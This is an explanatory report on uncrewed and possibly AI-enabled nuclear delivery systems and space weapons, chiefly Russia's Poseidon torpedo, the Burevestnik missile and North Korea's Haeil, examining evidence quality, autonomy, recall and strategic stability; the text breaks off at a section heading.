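# AI-Enabled Weapons That Carry Nuclear Warheads or Operate in Space: Proposals, Evidence and Strategic Stability

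## What the weapons are and how claims about them can be judged

Nuclear weapons have travelled without crews since the first long-range ballistic missiles entered service in the late 1950s, and almost all satellites are uncrewed. The newer developments are that software could decide much more of what a weapon does after people release it, and that some states want to station weapons in orbit. Russia says it has tested Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that reportedly steers itself. American officials accuse Russia of preparing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon. The United States is paying companies to develop interceptors that would orbit the Earth and shoot down missiles. Other ideas exist only in articles and think-tank papers. Commentators often call all of these "AI weapons", although several have not been shown to use AI.

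### Uncrewed, automated, autonomous and AI-enabled

"Uncrewed" means only that no person is on board. A drone that a pilot flies by radio from a distant base is uncrewed, even though the pilot makes every decision. An automated system carries out steps that people fixed in advance. An intercontinental ballistic missile, for example, measures its own motion and corrects any deviation from a stored path. People choose its target before launch, and nobody steers it afterward.

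An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of anti-missile systems on warships that detect and engage incoming missiles by themselves. The term "AI-enabled" refers instead to the use of machine learning or comparable software, rather than a fixed programme, for perception, planning or decisions. The Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, is AI-enabled. A person selects the target and the drone can then complete the attack alone, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (2026).

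A weapon can be autonomous without using AI, or use AI without being autonomous. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that air defences with autonomous modes generally run on simple rule-based software. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, long before modern machine learning. The Bumblebee has AI on board, but a human chooses what it hits. The line between "automated" and "autonomous" is less sharp. Transformer cites a 2019 ICRC report that found no clear technical distinction between them, and compares the range to that between a car with cruise control and one that drives itself. The most usable dividing line is whether the weapon selects its own targets, and most official definitions rely on it.

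Three terms describe the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With humans out of the loop, nobody approves attacks or can stop them once the weapon is active. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons in roughly this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive's categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked its target.

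Some cases are still hard to classify. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against such a formation based on a sighting 20 minutes old. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether a human chose those targets. The American wording may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

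The ICRC (2026) also refers to weapons that select and engage targets once activated. A United Nations expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the similar phrase "identify, select, and engage". The group adopted a final report with an agreed characterisation in September 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November states allowed two more years for work on an international instrument.

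### Three places where a machine may decide

Software might control any of three parts of a nuclear attack: the order to launch, the journey of the delivery vehicle (the missile, aircraft, torpedo or spacecraft that carries the warhead), and the choice of target.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the launch order as the end of a process with many interdependent systems. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, lists the five functions in American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. If a state fires on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, the whole process may take only minutes. In other crises leaders may have weeks. Software could take over the final steps, or it could shape the earlier ones by filtering what leaders see. In September 2025 Shanahan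 saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but thought it almost certain that AI would spread through neighbouring systems.

The second place a machine can have control is the journey, where it may simply follow a stored course or may avoid obstacles and plan a new route without satellite navigation. LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone that US forces used against Iran in February 2026, navigates autonomously towards a target and detonates on impact, according to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The length of the journey matters a good deal for a nuclear weapon. A torpedo that crosses 10,000 km of ocean at 100 km/h needs a little over four days, and radio signals penetrate seawater poorly. Its owner might agree to a ceasefire on the second day and have no sure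 way to call the torpedo back.

The third place is target choice, which arises only for some weapons. A torpedo sent against a harbour does not need to choose a target, because the harbour does not move. The same torpedo sent against a fleet would have to find the ships and tell them from other traffic. An interceptor in orbit would have a harder task, because it would have to pick out a missile during the boost phase, the first minutes of flight while the rocket motors burn. That would leave little time for a person to approve anything.

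Specialists divide the field along similar lines. Jill Hruby of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, separates automated retaliatory launch from autonomous nuclear-weapon systems and regards both as highly risky. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguish AI in nuclear command from AI in delivery platforms. They add a third area, AI in conventional forces that can affect a nuclear crisis.

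The main subject here is how a weapon travels to its target and how that target is chosen. Public promises mostly concern the launch order. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not settle what a torpedo's software may do days after launch.

### Deterrence, second strike and strategic stability

Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Between nuclear states, the threat depends on the ability to launch a second strike, meaning retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. If one side could destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack, the other side's threat would not be credible. Nuclear states therefore hide missiles in submarines and move them on trucks.

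Suppose a state has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 180 of them, leaving 20 for retaliation. If the attacker also has a defence that can stop 15, only five arrive. The same defence would have made little difference against all 200. A limited defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, and a rival may see a weapon as a threat even if its owner describes it as purely defensive.

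Strategic stability means that nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. SIPRI defines it more narrowly, covering only the incentive to strike first. New technology can strengthen or weaken stability. A weapon that is sure to survive an attack helps its owner retaliate and may calm that owner's fears, but one that can find or destroy the other side's retaliatory forces undermines that side's ability to retaliate and gives it more to fear. Shanahan gives the example of AI-enhanced sensors that could reliably locate submerged missile submarines. A state that no longer trusted its submarines to stay hidden would have more reason to fire before it lost them.

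A nuclear war can begin without a decision to start one. SIPRI distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental escalation, which results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. Autonomy affects the last two because a machine may attack something its owner would have left alone, and the other side has to guess whether the attack was intended.

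### The orbits that matter

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the Earth, where most satellites fly. Navigation satellites, such as GPS, fly much higher, at about 20,000 km. A satellite at 500 km moves at more than 7 km per second and circles the planet in about 95 minutes, so it is within reach of any one launch site only briefly. A state that always wants an orbiting interceptor within range of a given missile field therefore needs a great many interceptors.

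The United States keeps early-warning and military communications satellites in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stand still over the ground. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An enemy might disable one to win a conventional war, and the United States might mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear war.

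Intercontinental missiles also pass through space, often climbing above 1,000 km, but they come down about half an hour after launch without completing an orbit. A weapon in orbit can stay there for years, and observers cannot tell from its path alone what it carries.

### Six grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about these weapons falls into six grades, ranked roughly from strongest to weakest: observation in a test, an announcement by the owner, an allegation by a rival's intelligence service, a funded contract, a written proposal, and speculation. But a signed contract, for instance, is better proof that a programme exists than an intelligence claim that outsiders cannot check.

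A weapon has been observed in a test if someone other than its owner recorded the test by radar, satellite photograph or some other sensor. Such a record can establish that the machine exists and moves, and sometimes how far and how fast. Establishing reliability takes many trials. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success is compatible with a weapon that works only one time in twenty, and ten successes in a row are compatible with one that fails a quarter of the time. Autonomy is harder still to observe, because a weapon following a stored course can look identical from outside to one whose software works out the course on the way.

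Even use in battle may not establish whether a weapon is autonomous. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described attacks in Libya by the Turkish Kargu-2 drone without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this, according to Just Security. Part of the difficulty is that a drone able to attack without an operator's approval may still be required to have it, and the hardware would look the same either way. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", which usually means supervising attacks without having to approve each one, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each engagement.

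A state's announcement of a weapon shows what the state wants others to believe, and usually that some programme exists. States have good reasons to exaggerate. Deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, so a boast can provide some of a missile's deterrent effect for much less money. A state can also trade away an impressive weapon in arms talks, and announcing one flatters audiences at home. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the Soviet Union had hardly any that could reach America.

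Owners also make misleadingly reassuring claims about their weapons. A US defence official told NOTUS in 2026 that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the earlier version. The current version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control of the weapon.

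A rival's intelligence service may have intercepted messages or human sources that outsiders lack, but it can seldom publish what it learns from them, so the public has to take its conclusions on trust. The incentives again favour overstatement, because an analyst who misses a real weapon fares worse than one who warns of a weapon that never appears, and because a frightening rival helps to justify budgets. In the years of Khrushchev's boasts, American estimates projected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, a National Intelligence Estimate that drew on satellite photographs put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Such claims can still be true, but some are harder to check than others. When Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U attack drone as autonomous in 2025, Ukraine could hope to examine wreckage, which nobody can do with a satellite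 in orbit.

Contracts record sums, companies and requirements. They show that a government wants something enough to pay for work on it, but not whether it will work or enter service. The Pentagon's $100 million prize for voice-controlled drone swarms, which Transformer mentions, is evidence of demand. Contractors' descriptions need particular care because, as Just Security warns, companies will use whatever terms win the contract.

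A written proposal shows that a named person or office has argued for a weapon. Its weight depends on who wrote it, because a defence ministry's budget request may lead to a weapon, while most journal articles do not. Speculation starts from what technology might allow. Hruby's paper is largely speculation, since it tries to envision what AI could do in nuclear weapons. Such work can help identify dangers before anyone builds a weapon, but it is not evidence that any state intends to build one. It also dates quickly. In 2021, Hruby judged the technology too immature for fully autonomous nuclear weapons, and AI has advanced a long way since.

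A weapon can get different grades for different properties. The evidence that Poseidon exists, for example, is much better than the evidence about how it steers, and SIPRI says only that it will "reportedly" operate autonomously. The table therefore grades each weapon's existence and treats its autonomy separately.

| Weapon | Best public evidence that it exists | What is publicly known of its autonomy |
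|---|---|---|
| Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo | Announced by the owner, which reports a test | Uncrewed; reportedly steers itself; not shown to use AI or to select its own targets |
| Russian nuclear-armed satellite | Alleged by a rival's intelligence service; Russia denies it | Uncrewed; not shown to be autonomous or to use AI |
| American space-based interceptors | Funded by contract | Little time for human approval in the boost phase; no weapon in service to judge by |
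| Satellites that could attack other satellites | Manoeuvres observed by tracking; some systems announced by their owners | Uncrewed; tracking cannot show whether people or software control the approach |
| Nuclear weapons that would search for and choose their own targets | Proposed in writing or speculated | Autonomous by definition; no known hardware |

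## Uncrewed nuclear weapons that have been tested

Besides ballistic missiles, Cold War militaries built slower uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 1961 the US Air Force briefly fielded the Snark, an intercontinental cruise missile that flew for about ten hours and navigated, often inaccurately, by sighting stars and measuring its own motion. In 1956 one Snark left its test course off Florida, did not respond to the self-destruct signal, and disappeared towards Brazil, where a farmer reportedly found the wreckage in the early 1980s. The US Navy's DASH, a small drone helicopter of the 1960s, covered much shorter distances. Sailors on a destroyer flew it by radio over a submarine, where it could drop a torpedo or a nuclear depth charge. The Navy lost more than half of the 700 or so it bought, mostly because the electronics failed.

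The Soviet T-15 of the early 1950s came closest to the weapon Russia is now testing. It was a battery-powered torpedo about 24 metres long, with a thermonuclear warhead for use against American naval bases. The Soviet Navy never deployed it. Lemmer (2022) recounts in *Poseidon* that the physicist Andrei Sakharov conceived a nuclear-powered successor in the 1960s and that, by Sakharov's account, naval leaders rejected it. Because the T-15 ran on a battery, its submarine would have had to come close to the American coast before firing, whereas a reactor would let a torpedo set out from Russian waters.

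### Poseidon, from a television leak to sea trials

Poseidon first appeared in public in November 2015, when Russian television filmed a page in a briefing book at a meeting between Vladimir Putin and defence industry officials. The page showed a project called Status-6, labelled an "autonomous underwater vehicle", according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). The weapon's purpose, as stated on the page, was to hit economic targets on an enemy's coast and leave large areas too radioactive to use for a long time, according to an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, translated by 凤凰网 as *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026). Lemmer thinks someone may have staged the leak, and many commentators wondered whether the project was propaganda.

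The US government took the project seriously. C4ISRNET's *Russia hints at a nuclear armed drone submarine for 2027* (2018) reported that a draft of the Pentagon's nuclear posture review, which became public in January 2018, listed Status-6 under the American name Kanyon. Putin presented the weapon that March, along with several other new nuclear systems. Lemmer cites a US intelligence assessment that the weapon had undergone at least 11 trials and was expected to enter service in 2027.

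The best independent evidence for Poseidon comes from satellite photographs of the equipment it requires. The torpedo is far too big for an ordinary torpedo tube, so Russia needs special submarines, ships and port facilities. Lemmer points to the Sarov, a submarine heavily modified for testing, and to launch tubes visible in pictures of the Severodvinsk naval base from August 2021. Satellite images from that summer also showed an object of about Poseidon's dimensions aboard the support ship Akademik Aleksandrov, though TWZ cautions that it may have been a stand-in.

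The Belgorod, which entered service in 2022, is the first submarine able to carry Poseidon operationally and has room for six. In January 2023 the state news agency TASS reported that the submarine had launched Poseidon mock-ups. According to TWZ, these were probably ejection tests without a running reactor. Days later TASS reported that Russia had manufactured the first batch of Poseidons.

On 29 October 2025, Putin announced that Russia had tested a Poseidon the day before. He said that a submarine had launched the torpedo with a booster engine and that its reactor had then started for the first time and driven it "for a certain period of time". He did not say where the test took place or how far the torpedo went, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). TWZ found no independent verification and few of the usual signs of a test, such as Russian monitoring vessels or NATO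 surveillance aircraft. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen found six unidentified ships off Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test archipelago, well away from civilian routes on the day of the test, but he called the finding preliminary. The submarines and launch tubes are good evidence that Russia has built some very large torpedo, but only Putin's statement supports the claim that its reactor works at sea.

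Three days after the announcement, Russia launched the Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed from the start to carry Poseidon. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that construction began in July 2014 and that the navy expected the boat in 2020. According to several Russian military blogs, it left the shipyard for its first sea trial on 17 August 2026, though neither the yard nor state media announced the voyage. The Khabarovsk can reportedly carry six Poseidons and will go to the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a facility for the weapon. Work on a second boat, the Orenburg, began in 2025. It is not publicly known whether work on a third has started.

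Russia has not yet said that Poseidon is in service. In May 2026 Putin said the work was in its final stage, according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. In July he said Russia was "moving toward completing it and putting it on combat duty", as quoted in Sputnik's *Putin Calls for Decisive Action Against Attempts to Disrupt Russian Merchant Fleet* (2026). The experts in the October Izvestia article said trials were continuing, probably from the Belgorod. They expected the navy to receive the Khabarovsk within a year or two and the first Poseidons to begin patrols before 2030, possibly some years later than the American estimate.

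Russian media have mentioned 30 torpedoes on four submarines. Richard Connolly of the Royal United Services Institute in London calls them "boutique torpedoes" that Russia does not build in large numbers, according to Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν* (2026). Outsiders will have to keep counting from photographs because New START, the last treaty that allowed American inspections of Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

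### Size, speed and yield

Almost every published figure for Poseidon comes from Russian media or from analysts who have never examined one. The estimates agree fairly well on its size but not on its speed or explosive yield.

The Cyprus Mail reports that analysts believe the torpedo can travel at about 185 km/h (100 knots). TWZ suspects that this is an exaggeration. One reason for doubt is that the power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so 185 km/h would take nearly three times as much power as 130 km/h. Even 130 km/h would be faster than conventional torpedoes, which Lemmer puts at about 93 km/h (50 knots).

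Arms control experts generally estimate Poseidon's yield at two megatons, well over a hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Monch's *POSEIDON Reported to Have 2MT Warhead* had already given that figure in 2018. Much larger estimates have weaker support. *Το υποβρύχιο-εφιάλτης της Ρωσίας*, on the Greek site Gazzetta, gives a range of 2 to 10 megatons and cites unnamed sources for figures up to 100. Sakharov's proposal in the 1960s involved a 100-megaton charge, which may have influenced descriptions of the new weapon. Putin said in 2025 only that Poseidon's power was significantly greater than that of the Sarmat, Russia's newest intercontinental missile. The Sarmat is designed to carry several warheads, so his claim could be true of a two-megaton Poseidon if he meant a single Sarmat warhead, but probably not if he meant the full load.

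| Property | Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 m | Russian media, according to the Cyprus Mail |
| | 24 m | Nilsen |
| | about 25 m | Lemmer |
| Diameter | 1.8 m | Russian media, according to the Cyprus Mail |
| | 1.5 to 2 m | Lemmer |
| Weight | 100 tonnes | Russian media, according to the Cyprus Mail |
| Top speed | 110 to 130 km/h | The Izvestia article |
| | up to 130 km/h | Lemmer |
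| | 185 km/h | Unnamed analysts, according to the Cyprus Mail |
| | 200 km/h | Russian media, according to Newsday |
| Maximum depth | 1,000 m | Lemmer and Nilsen |
| Range | 10,000 km | Unnamed analysts, according to the Cyprus Mail |
| | practically unlimited | Lemmer |
| Yield | 2 megatons | Arms control experts, according to the Cyprus Mail |
| | 2 to 10 megatons, or even 100 | Unnamed sources, according to Gazzetta |

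### The "radioactive tsunami"

Russian media have reported that Poseidon would explode near a coast and flood it with a radioactive tsunami. In October 2026 Vladimir Maltsev, head of a Russian group that supports the navy, spoke of a "shock wave" of up to 200 metres, according to Sputnik's *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026). TWZ calls the tsunami reports debatable.

An earthquake causes a tsunami by moving the seabed over an area that can be hundreds of kilometres long. The resulting wave is so long that it loses little energy as it crosses an ocean, and it piles up when it reaches the shore. An explosion pushes water outwards from a single point, which produces much shorter waves. These lose height as they spread out, and the larger ones tend to break on the shallow continental shelf before they reach land.

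The United States measured such waves in 1946 in the Baker test, when it exploded a bomb of about 23 kilotons underwater in the lagoon of Bikini Atoll. The highest wave was about 29 metres high some 300 metres from the explosion, and had dropped below 3 metres before it had travelled 4 km. Wave height therefore fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance. It also grows with roughly the square root of the yield. A two-megaton explosion would have nearly 90 times Baker's yield, so its waves would be about nine times as high at the same distance, or roughly 9 metres at 10 km and 1 metre at 100 km. Deeper water might double those heights. A 200-metre wave could therefore occur within about a kilometre of the explosion, but not at a city tens of kilometres away.

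The part of the claim about radioactive contamination is much more plausible. The Baker test drenched the target ships in contaminated spray, and the Navy had so little success cleaning them that the United States cancelled the next test in the series. A Poseidon that exploded inside a harbour would destroy the port and contaminate the city around it, which is close to the purpose stated on the page leaked in 2015. Lemmer notes, however, that an ordinary missile warhead exploding in the air would probably do more damage to a city.

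### How it could find its way

Seawater absorbs radio waves, so a vehicle at depth cannot use satellite navigation. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes the instruments that underwater vehicles use instead. Russia has not published details of Poseidon's navigation system, but it could use such instruments to reach a fixed target.

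Before launch, the submarine's crew would load the starting position, route and target. An inertial navigation system would then estimate the torpedo's position by measuring each acceleration and turn and adding them up. Small errors accumulate, and an uncorrected heading error of a tenth of a degree would put the torpedo about 17 km off course after 10,000 km. Doppler sonar, which measures speed by bouncing sound off the seabed, can reduce the drift, but only when the torpedo is fairly close to the bottom. Much of the open ocean is about 4 km deep, and Poseidon reportedly goes no deeper than 1 km.

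Near the coast, where the seabed rises, the torpedo could correct its position by comparing the depths it measures with a stored map. It would then follow a stored path towards the harbour, and the warhead would explode at a set place or time. The sonar it uses to measure depth could also reveal its presence, and at high speed the torpedo's own noise would interfere with the sonar.

None of these steps requires machine learning. American cruise missiles were already matching the terrain below them to stored maps in the 1980s. Furgolle describes navigation as still a crucial problem for underwater drones that are meant to do more than follow a programmed path or a regular route. A torpedo aimed at a port only has to follow a programmed path, and a two-megaton warhead would devastate the port even if the torpedo missed by a kilometre.

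Defense Magazine's *Another Russian Nuclear-Powered Weapon System* finds no technical evidence for the performance that the Kremlin claims. It lists autonomous navigation at great depth among the project's main challenges, along with building a small, reliable reactor.

### Orders under water and the problem of recall

Furgolle explains that very-low-frequency radio penetrates only a few tens of metres of seawater. Lower frequencies go deeper, but they need antennas kilometres long and carry so little information that even a few characters can take minutes. Low-frequency sound travels far under water, but it bends as temperature and pressure change, and an enemy's hydrophones could detect it. Submarines avoid these limits by using a floating buoy, a mast or an antenna towed near the surface. Furgolle considers these devices poorly suited to small drones. Poseidon has more room for them, but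 it could hardly tow an antenna at more than 100 km/h.

For Moscow to be able to recall it, the torpedo would probably have to slow down at set times and come close enough to the surface to receive a signal. Its software would have to authenticate the message before turning the torpedo around, sinking it or disarming its warhead. Moscow would not know whether the recall had worked unless the torpedo transmitted a reply, which would risk revealing its position.

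The designers also have to decide what happens if no message arrives. If the torpedo carries on by default, it could miss a recall and destroy a city after the war has ended. If it stops by default, an enemy could disable it by destroying Russia's transmitters, and it would fail in the situation Russia says it is for, retaliation after a devastating first strike. It is not publicly known whether Russia built in a recall or, if it did, which default it chose.

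Lemmer leaves open whether Poseidon can be recalled and how autonomous it is, and describes two very different weapons it could be. One is a large torpedo that runs straight to a programmed city without further contact. The other is a vehicle that roams the oceans for months, in regular contact with Moscow, until it gets an order to attack. In the Izvestia article, Russian military expert Dmitry Boltenkov described something between the two, in which Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and start when it received a signal. There have also been rumours of a version called Skif that would be launched from the seabed.

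The torpedo may be unable to roam for months. Furgolle writes that the designers probably intended its reactor for short bursts, not long operation. Waiting with the reactor off would fit that design, but the torpedo would still need a receiver that works for months without maintenance.

Sibnet's *Ядерный «Посейдон» сделает бессмысленной подводную оборону США* reports a more alarming suggestion from Thomas Siu, a military expert, that Perimeter could send Poseidons already on patrol against American ports. Perimeter is a Soviet-built system meant to ensure that a launch order gets through even if an attack has killed the leadership. An automated order would then go to an uncrewed delivery vehicle, with few or no people in between. Siu's suggestion is speculation, and it assumes that Poseidons patrol the oceans and that a signal can reach them there.

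### Two to four days in the water

At its claimed speed of 185 km/h, Poseidon would take about 54 hours to travel 10,000 km, a distance an intercontinental missile covers in well under an hour. The same journey would take 77 hours at 130 km/h and 91 hours at 110 km/h.

These are minimum times, because they assume top speed throughout. A vehicle moving that fast is loud, and Lemmer notes that Poseidon might travel more slowly to avoid detection. At 25 knots, roughly the speed of an American attack submarine, it would take nine days to cover 10,000 km. Slowing down would make the torpedo harder to hear but give an enemy more days to search for it, which casts some doubt on Putin's claim that nothing can intercept it.

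The long journey could also make Poseidon useful in a crisis. William Alberque, a former NATO official whom Newsit quotes from the Telegraph, imagines Russia launching Poseidons at the start of a conflict and announcing that they will strike American submarine bases if the United States intervenes. Such a threat depends on the link described above, because the United States gains nothing by staying out unless Russia can recall the torpedoes. The Americans must also believe that the recall will work.

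### Whether Poseidon has AI on board

There is no public evidence that Poseidon uses AI. The closest thing to evidence is the word "autonomous", which appears in the 2015 leak, in the Pentagon's 2018 draft and in the work of the submarine analyst H. I. Sutton, who calls Poseidon an autonomous torpedo. In naval usage the word often means only that nobody steers the vehicle by remote control, so it does not establish that the software selects targets or uses machine learning. Sutton also describes the weapon as "not well understood", according to Navy Leaders' *Russia claims nuclear underwater drone test success*.

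Морская наука и техника's *Здесь создается кибернетическая экосистема* (2025) reports that the Rubin design bureau in St Petersburg, which leads the development of Poseidon, is introducing elements of AI into its production of underwater robots. Using AI in production does not mean that Poseidon itself contains any.

In July 2018, Russia's defence ministry gave Poseidon a second role, attacking groups of warships. The case for AI would be stronger if Poseidon could really do this. An aircraft carrier can travel well over 1,000 km in two days, so a torpedo launched from far away would need either updates from Moscow or the ability to find and choose the ships itself, perhaps with passive sonar. That ability would make it an autonomous weapon. Lemmer reports that some analysts doubt it can do this. Furgolle writes that fully autonomous military operation of underwater drones in general is still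 at a very early stage, and that object recognition is less advanced under water than on land or in the air.

Another Rubin project, the Cephalopod, was also revealed in the 2015 leak. It is a small uncrewed submarine with a large sonar and its own torpedoes. Covert Shores' *Russian ‘Cephalopod’ Armed Autonomous Underwater Vehicle (AUV) program* describes it as closer than Poseidon to the popular image of a killer underwater drone.

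### Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered cruise missile

Putin announced the Burevestnik in March 2018, in the same speech as Poseidon. It is a nuclear-armed cruise missile with a small reactor in place of most of its fuel, so in principle it can fly for days and approach from any direction. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War and gave them up as too hazardous. Many Western experts doubt that such an engine can be reliable.

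By 2019 Russia had tested its Burevestnik cruise missile at least 13 times, and only two of those tests were even partly successful, according to the US intelligence and Western analyses cited in Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile* (2026).

On 8 August 2019, an explosion on an offshore platform at the Nyonoksa test range, on the White Sea, killed five nuclear specialists. Two servicemen also died, presumably of acute radiation sickness. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) states that a Burevestnik prototype exploded. Russian officials never named the weapon, so the identification rests on the American government's statement that the accident happened while Russia was recovering a missile from the seabed after a failed test. Outsiders had better evidence that a reactor was involved. Radiation briefly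 rose in nearby Severodvinsk, and Russia's own weather service detected short-lived isotopes that nuclear fission produces.

General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 km in 15 hours on 21 October 2025. That is an average of about 930 km/h, a plausible speed for a cruise missile. If the distance is right, the reactor must have worked, because no conventionally fuelled cruise missile flies nearly that far. But Gerasimov did not give the route, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia announces successful test of Burevestnik intercontinental nuclear missile* (2025) points out, and the defence ministry released no video of the flight. The head of Norway's military intelligence service confirmed a launch on Novaya Zemlya, but the claimed distance and duration come from Gerasimov's report.

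Russia may be preparing to repeat the test. In August 2026 both of its Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record their data, arrived at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). Groups of ships like those Russia uses to search for fallen missiles appeared in the Barents and Kara Seas at about the same time. After the 2025 flight, Putin said Russia still had to work out how to use the missile and to prepare bases for it. In September 2024 the analyst Decker Eveleth had identified a possible launch site next to a warhead store at Vologda, nearly 500 km from Moscow.

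The Burevestnik is uncrewed and has not been shown to use AI. Gerasimov reported that it had completed all its "prescribed" manoeuvres, which suggests that people planned the flight in advance. It could receive orders by satellite radio in flight, so it should be easier to recall than Poseidon, but Russia has not said publicly whether it can be recalled.

### Haeil, North Korea's underwater drone

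North Korea announced its own nuclear underwater drone, Haeil (Korean for "tsunami"), in March 2023. State media said that it had cruised for more than 59 hours and then detonated off the east coast, according to TRT World's *North Korea tests new underwater 'nuclear attack drone'*. They said it was meant to destroy naval groups and ports by causing a "radioactive tsunami", and that it could be deployed from any coast or port or towed by a ship. They gave no details of its nuclear capabilities.

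A second model, Haeil-2, followed in April 2023. It supposedly travelled 1,000 km in 71 hours and 6 minutes and hit a simulated target. Its average speed would have been 14 km/h, about a tenth of the speed commonly estimated for Poseidon. At that speed, the drone could reach South Korean ports and parts of Japan, but would take weeks to cross the Pacific. The tsunami claim is also weaker than Russia's, because scaling from the Baker test gives a wave only about 2 metres high at 10 km from a 100-kiloton warhead.

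Outsiders have been able to verify very little of this. North Korea displayed large, torpedo-shaped Haeil drones at a parade in Pyongyang in July 2023, but observers could not tell from the parade whether they run or carry a warhead. South Korea's military said in 2023 that North Korea seemed to be developing an underwater drone, but that it was probably at an early stage and the test claims might be exaggerated or invented. Analysts quoted in TV Azteca's *Corea del Norte realiza prueba con un dron submarino nuclear* also doubted that it was ready to deploy. North Korea claimed another test in 2024.

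Jeong, in *North Korea's underwater threat demands vigilance*, warns against treating the tests as mere bluff and recalls the sinking of the South Korean corvette Cheonan in 2010. Investigators recovered the propulsion unit of a North Korean torpedo from that attack. This is good evidence that North Korea can build a working conventional torpedo, but a drone that runs for three days and carries a nuclear warhead is much harder to build.

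There is also no sign of AI on the Haeil. State media said the drone travelled in ovals and figures of eight during its first test, a course that a simple stored programme can produce.

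## Intelligence claims about a Russian nuclear-armed satellite

Foreign governments and their intelligence services accuse Russia of preparing to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Russia denies this, whereas it announced Poseidon and the Burevestnik itself. The alleged plan has a Soviet precedent, because from the late 1960s the Soviet Union kept missiles that would have sent nuclear warheads through orbit to their targets.

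The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system would have put its warhead into low orbit, carried it partway around the planet, then fired a small rocket to slow it so that it fell on its target. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) explains that such a warhead could approach the United States over Antarctica, while American warning radars pointed north. The Soviet Union first launched the missile in 1965, declared the system operational in 1968 after 20 launches, and dismantled it in 1983. The United States chose not to treat it as a breach of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, because the warhead would not have completed a full orbit. According to Stein, the system was too inaccurate to seriously threaten American nuclear forces.

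American officials say China tested a similar system in 2021, with a glider that flew around the world before it came down. China's government called the flight a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) forecast that China would have about 60 orbital bombardment missiles by 2035 and Russia about 12 (SatNews, *Defense Intelligence Agency releases ‘Golden Dome’ missile threat assessment*, 2025). Stein considers the Sarmat, which Russia tested in May 2026, a revival of the Soviet idea.

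These missiles would spend about an hour in space before striking the ground. The satellite that Russia is accused of preparing would stay in orbit, perhaps for years, and would target other satellites.

### Cosmos 2553

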